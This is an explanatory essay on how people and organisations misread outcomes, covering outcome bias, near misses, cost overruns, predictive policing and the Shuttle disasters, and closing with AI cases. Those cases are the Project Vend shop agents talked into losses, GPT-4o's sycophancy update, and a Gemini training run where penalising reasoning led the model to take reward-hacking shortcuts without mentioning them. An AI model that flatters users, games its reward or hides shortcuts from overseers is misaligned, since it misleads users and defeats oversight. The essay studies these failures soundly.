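An agent could protect itself with a prior that allows for losses it hasn't seen. By the rule of three, 20 draws without a loss are consistent with a risk of up to about 15%. An agent that began by treating every probability of loss as equally likely would put the chance of a loss at 11% after seven draws without one, close to the true 10% in the last row. But to refuse that gamble, it would also need to know that the loss could be as large as 32, and it can't learn this from draws that contain no loss.

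### Good decisions with bad results

A single result is a very small sample of what a decision could have led to. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested whether people can set the result aside when they judge a decision. It is often reasonable to consider the result, because a bad one is some evidence of a bad decision if the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey therefore gave participants all the information the decision-maker had.

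In one case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that has forced him to stop working. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. Twenty students rated this decision and others like it on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all matched pairs of cases, the difference averaged 0.70.

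The students rated both versions of each case, and many said they had remembered and repeated their first answer, which probably made the difference smaller. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, showed each of 692 people only one version of the heart case. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Nobody rated the decision without knowing the result, so the experiment can't show whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them.

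Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students whether results should count when judging a decision. Seven said no but still showed the bias. In the larger experiment, only 44 people said that the result should not count, and they too rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96). Most of the others thought that it should count, so their bias comes more from a principle they accept than from a lapse of attention.

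Participants could have suspected that a real physician knew more than the description included. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, a fair roulette wheel decided the results, so nobody could have known more. Participants judged a man who turned down $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated this choice at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The gamble's result affected their ratings even when he took the $200. They rated that choice at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

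The participants rated other people's decisions, but similar judgements can lead people to remove good decision-makers or drop good policies. If a hospital stopped a surgeon from operating after the first death, a surgeon who accepted only patients like the man in the example would last 12.5 operations on average. Averaging many results would prevent this, because a policy's average result reflects its quality. The bias does most harm where decisions are rare and each one has a visible result.

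### Near misses

In a near miss, luck prevents a failure, so the result alone looks like a success. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and lower after a failure.

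In further experiments, participants operated a simulated Mars rover. All saw the same data on failures, and some also read about earlier near misses. Those who read about the near misses chose the riskier option more often.

Dillon and Tinsley concluded that near misses made people feel safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability. They had also considered whether participants took each near miss as evidence that the risk was low, as the shop agent does with a clean delivery. They suggest that the feeling of safety comes from association and the estimate from following rules. If so, better statistics would not be enough to correct the behaviour, since the participants' stated beliefs were not the problem. This mismatch between belief and behaviour resembles the belief–action gap in language-model agents.

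*The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) reports the opposite reaction in seven experiments with 841 students. In each of 400 rounds, students chose a house in one of three villages. One village was safe. In each of the other two, the student's house had a 0.9% chance per round of being hit by a disaster. Disasters in one of these villages were rare but struck nearly every house, while those in the other were more frequent but struck only a few. The screen showed the odds throughout. Students became slightly more likely to move when a disaster hit neighbouring houses but missed their own, and a direct hit had a much larger effect.

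The difference may lie in what people could see. Liang and colleagues blackened the damaged houses on the map, so people could see that a near miss had been a disaster for others. Dillon's *Close encounters* also emphasises that the nature of a near miss matters, and describes a survey of evacuations in South Carolina in 1996. The survey found no sign that people took Hurricane Fran less seriously because Hurricane Bertha had missed them earlier that year.

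The students didn't learn to choose well even when disasters hit their own houses. In half of the rounds, the risky villages were worth about 7.5 points on average and the safe one 10, but students still chose the risky ones 48% of the time. They also reacted more strongly to a disaster that struck a whole village than to one that struck a few houses, although the risk to their own house was the same. They already knew the odds, so neither kind of disaster gave them new information about the risk.

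### Overconfidence

Learning is harder still when people have to use a result to judge themselves. In *Managing Self-Confidence* (2022), Markus Möbius and colleagues tested whether feedback corrects overconfidence. They gave 656 students a quiz, then sent each student four messages about whether they had scored in the top half. The students knew that each message had a 75% chance of being right.

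The students changed their beliefs too little overall and gave good news more weight than bad. A student who starts at 50% and receives two favourable and two unfavourable messages should end up back at 50%, but this imbalance would leave the student above 50%. Both biases were much weaker in a version of the experiment where the feedback was not about the participant's own ability.

That feedback was noisy, but it was only about the student. The overconfident manager's results also depend on a teammate, and the theory of misguided learning predicts that the manager will draw the wrong conclusion about the teammate. Alexander Coutts, Leonie Gerhards and Zahra Murad studied a similar situation in *What to Blame?* (2024), where feedback combined a participant's ability with a teammate's. Participants interpreted this feedback with a self-serving bias, but they updated without bias when a random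 quantity replaced the teammate. A second unknown cause therefore does not always distort learning, and it seems to matter whether that cause is another person.

The quiz experiment could not show the manager's long decline, because the students received only four messages and their actions could not affect those messages. An artificial agent with no self-image to protect might avoid the bias towards good news, but it could still decline as the manager did if its designers gave it too high an estimate of its own ability.

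## Records from systems and organisations in use

Records from real projects can show that an error happens outside proofs and laboratories. They are a poor guide to how often it happens, because most cases become public after something goes wrong or because an organisation chose to publish them. They also rarely show what would have happened otherwise. If a company changes its software, its instructions and its staff in the same few months, nobody can tell which change improved its results.

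### Forecast and actual costs

The California Department of Transportation has an unusually useful record of past choices because it includes losing bids as well as winning ones. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*, studied 5,610 of its highway projects from 2000 to 2014, each with 1 to 33 bids. The winning bids totalled $24.88 billion, but the projects cost $27.65 billion, or 11.1% more.

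Contractors may have bid too low in general. The optimizer's curse would also produce a gap, because a bid that underestimates the cost is more likely to be the lowest. To separate the two causes, Vilkkumaa and Liesiö used 131 projects for which Caltrans received only one bid, so there was no selection between bids. From these they estimated that bids in general were about 2.7% too low. This general underbidding accounts for 24% of the gap, and selection accounts for 67%. Their model does not explain the other 9%.

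The margins of error are wide, at 0–45% for general underbidding and 49–82% for selection. The split also assumes that lone bidders make the same errors as competing ones. A contractor who expects no rivals has less reason to bid low on purpose, so the true share of underbidding could be higher.

Caltrans could have forecast its costs much better with information it already had. Its engineers estimate the cost of every project from the quantities of material and standard prices. Combining each bid with the engineers' estimate would have cut the gap from 11.1% to 2.3%. For example, a bid of $8 million and an estimate of $10 million, with equal weights, give a forecast of about $9.1 million. But like any shrinkage of equally noisy estimates, the formula leaves the bids for a project in the same order, so Caltrans would have hired the same contractors.

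Other organisations' forecasts are also too optimistic. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö cite studies in which companies overstated the revenue from about 80% of their capital investments. Long experience doesn't seem to have corrected this in transport. In 2002, Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl compared forecast and actual costs for 258 large transport projects in 20 countries. About nine in ten cost more than forecast. Across the whole sample, actual costs averaged 28% above forecast, and the overruns had not shrunk in 70 years.

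Flyvbjerg and his co-authors concluded that the people promoting these projects understate costs deliberately, since honest forecasters would have learned from so many overruns. The optimizer's curse weakens that inference, because it produces overruns even when forecasts are unbiased. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö therefore warn against punishing forecasters for a shortfall that may come mostly from how managers choose among options. They recommend that organisations also record their estimates for the options they reject.

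Weather forecasters show that learning from a long record of outcomes can work. By the 1970s, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler had found American forecasters whose stated chances of rain were close to the actual frequencies, so that it rained on roughly 30% of the occasions when they gave a 30% chance. Forecasters learn the result of every forecast within a day, whereas a transport agency waits years for results and gets them only for the projects it builds.

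### Arrests recorded where the police go

Some systems affect which results get recorded. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac studied this problem using drug arrests in Oakland, California. They used the city's 2010 records to train the published algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial program that police use to predict where crime will occur.

Oakland's police had made most of their drug arrests in a few poor and mainly non-white areas. Lum and Isaac estimated from a national health survey that drug use was spread much more evenly across the city. The program would still have sent patrols to the areas with many past arrests, and would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar.

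They then simulated what would happen if patrols found 20% more crime in the places the program chose, and the program learned from the new records. It predicted with increasing confidence that crime was concentrated in those places.

A smaller example shows why retraining doesn't help. Suppose two districts have equal crime, and a patrol would find five crimes a day in either. The records begin with 60 crimes in the first district and 40 in the second, and the program sends the only patrol to the district with more recorded crime. The patrol finds crime there every day, as the program predicted. After 100 days the records show 560 crimes and 40, and the first district's share has risen from 60% to 93%.

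The program's error comes from an incomplete model, with no hypothesis in which the number of recorded crimes depends on where the police look. Sending patrols in proportion to the records is a milder rule, but Danielle Ensign and colleagues showed in 2018 that it eventually sends nearly all patrols to one district if that district has even slightly more crime.

Their remedy gives a recorded crime less weight the more often patrols visit its district. If the patrol spends 90 days in the first district and 10 in the second, it finds 450 crimes in the first and 50 in the second. Dividing each count by the days spent in that district gives five crimes a day for both. The remedy works only if the patrol sometimes visits the second district, because otherwise there would be no recorded crimes there to weight.

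Lum and Isaac simulated the program on real records, because Oakland's police were not using it. Their estimate of drug use also depends on honest survey answers, and the police may have been responding to street dealing, which the survey didn't measure. PredPol has said that it doesn't predict drug crimes, because officers' choices influence how many they record. It relies instead on crimes that victims report. This only reduces the problem, since people in some areas are less willing to call the police. Oakland's records appeared misleading only when compared with a survey that didn't depend on patrols.

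### Successful flights and the Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where rubber rings called O-rings were supposed to form a seal. It was the Shuttle's 25th flight, and the previous 24 had all returned.

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expect to lose only one.

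The flights themselves could hardly have settled the disagreement before the accident.

| | If the risk is 1 in 100,000 | If the risk is 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of 24 flights without a loss | 99.98% | 79% |
| Chance of a loss on the next flight | 0.001% | 1% |

Someone who started with even odds between the two figures would have given the managers' figure a probability of only 56% after 24 successes. The risk could still have been as high as 1 in 8 by the rule of three. The accident then shifted the odds by a factor of 1,000 towards the engineers' figure, which would leave it ahead by nearly 800 to 1.

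However, the record did contain near misses, because gas had damaged the O-rings on several earlier flights. The designers had not expected any erosion, but when it reached a third of one ring's radius, officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. The crack is a sign that the engineers don't understand the bridge, even though it is still standing. He compared flying again because earlier flights had succeeded to playing Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little reassurance about the next. In the near-miss experiments described earlier, people also treated lucky escapes as successes.

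NASA and its contractor also left out part of the evidence. The evening before the launch, engineers at the contractor, Morton Thiokol, warned that cold might stop the rings from sealing. The officials who discussed the warning looked at the flights with damaged rings, which had taken place in both warm and cool weather, but did not compare them with the flights that had no damage. The commission later made this comparison and found damage on 3 of the 20 flights with joint temperatures of 66°F (19°C) or more, and on all 4 of the colder flights. *Challenger* took off in air 15°F colder than on any previous launch.

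NASA misjudged the risk posed by a joint in the Space Shuttle's booster rockets. It took the fatal loss of Challenger and an outside investigation to expose the error. Redesigning the joint removed the immediate danger, and NASA flew the Shuttle another 110 times without losing one to the same fault.

NASA continued to rely on past success after the redesign. Insulating foam broke off the Shuttle's fuel tank during launch on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable pictures. Because those Shuttles had all returned, NASA came to treat the foam as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a piece of foam broke a hole in *Columbia*'s wing, and the Shuttle disintegrated on its way back to Earth. The programme ended in 2011 with two losses in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

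### AI agents running shops

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the company's first trial of one of its Claude models as a shopkeeper, run in 2025 with the evaluation company Andon Labs. For about a month, an agent called Claudius, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It was instructed to make a profit, and it chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers.

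Claudius lost money running a shop. When someone offered it $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It also charged $3 for a drink that employees could take free from the fridge next to the shop, and continued to do so after a customer pointed this out.

The discounts are the clearest test of whether Claudius learned. It was giving Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up about 99% of its customers. When an employee questioned this, Claudius agreed and later announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. As with the models in the simulated produce business, reaching the right conclusion didn't reliably change what the agent did.

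Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) covers the following months, when the business grew to three cities and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. The people running the trial had switched to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and made several other changes.

| Problem in the first trial | What the staff changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Selling below cost | The stock list now showed what each item had cost, and Claudius had to research a price before quoting it | Prices rose and usually left a profit |
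| Promising delivery too soon | Claudius had to check delivery times first | Customers got longer but more realistic estimates |
| Giving too many discounts | A second AI agent became its manager, and both agents got firmer instructions | After the manager arrived, discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled |
| Giving in to persuasive customers | The newer models and instructions helped in ordinary sales | Employees could still talk Claudius into bad decisions |

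The manager was a poor check on Claudius because it ran on the same model and shared many of the same weaknesses. It approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.

Anthropic considers the compulsory price and delivery checks among the most effective changes. The trial can't show how much each change contributed, because the changes overlapped and employees had also grown tired of pressing for discounts. However, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* persuaded the vending agent to give away its entire stock.

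Anthropic suspects that many of these mistakes came from training the models to be helpful, which led Claudius to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, Claudius had a misranked goal, because it put pleasing the customer above making a profit. But Claudius also dropped plans it had agreed to and missed profitable sales that would have pleased the customer, which looks more like the belief–action gap. In either case, people did most of the correcting, by noticing the losses and changing the tools, instructions and models.

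Luna, an AI agent that manages a San Francisco shop called Andon Market, started with $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that within two weeks of opening, Luna had placed large unnecessary orders and mishandled employees' schedules. Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, and the shop was still losing money in September 2026. In August 2026, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it had written and needed a reminder of it before the dismissal.

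An AI-run café in Stockholm was also unprofitable in November. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that it made fewer than ten sales on most days and that running the AI often cost as much as the café took in. Many new shops and cafés lose money under human managers too, so these losses alone don't show that the agents chose badly. Luna's forgotten policy is better evidence, because an agent that learns through written notes has to consult them to use what it learned.

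### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on a mixture of reward signals, and for this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

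User ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. The new reward signal based on these ratings and the other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 8 and a flattering one 6, while users rate them 5 and 9. If user ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8. More ratings of the same kind would only strengthen the evidence that users like flattery.

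OpenAI's checks before the release had a similar weakness. The standard tests gave good results, but none of the required tests measured flattery. Users in a small trial liked the new model, while some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the positive results and released the update.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, it had seen enough of the model's behaviour in use to judge that behaviour unacceptable. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The error was a misranked goal, caused by a proxy reward that gave too much weight to approval. Results from real use exposed the error only when people judged them by a standard other than the ratings.

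OpenAI then added tests for flattery and allowed itself to block a release over the model's behaviour even when its metrics are good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That change should help with advice that users come to regret, but it would not help where they stay satisfied with flattery.

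### A penalty on the wrong text

Changing a training signal can also hide a problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways of earning the reward without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Developers look for shortcuts partly by reading this reasoning, so the penalty affected the evidence they would use to check whether the penalty had worked.

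Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that was not part of any released model. Mentions of shortcuts fell by 61% during the run, but features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

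If the 26% rise reflects a real increase, there were 1,260 shortcuts at the end for every 1,000 at the start. The model would have mentioned 888 of the 1,000 and about 801 of the 1,260, so someone who counted only the shortcuts it admitted to would have concluded that they fell by 10%. Google found the rise because it also examined the solutions. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the model learned to mention them less often because the penalty took its reasoning into account.
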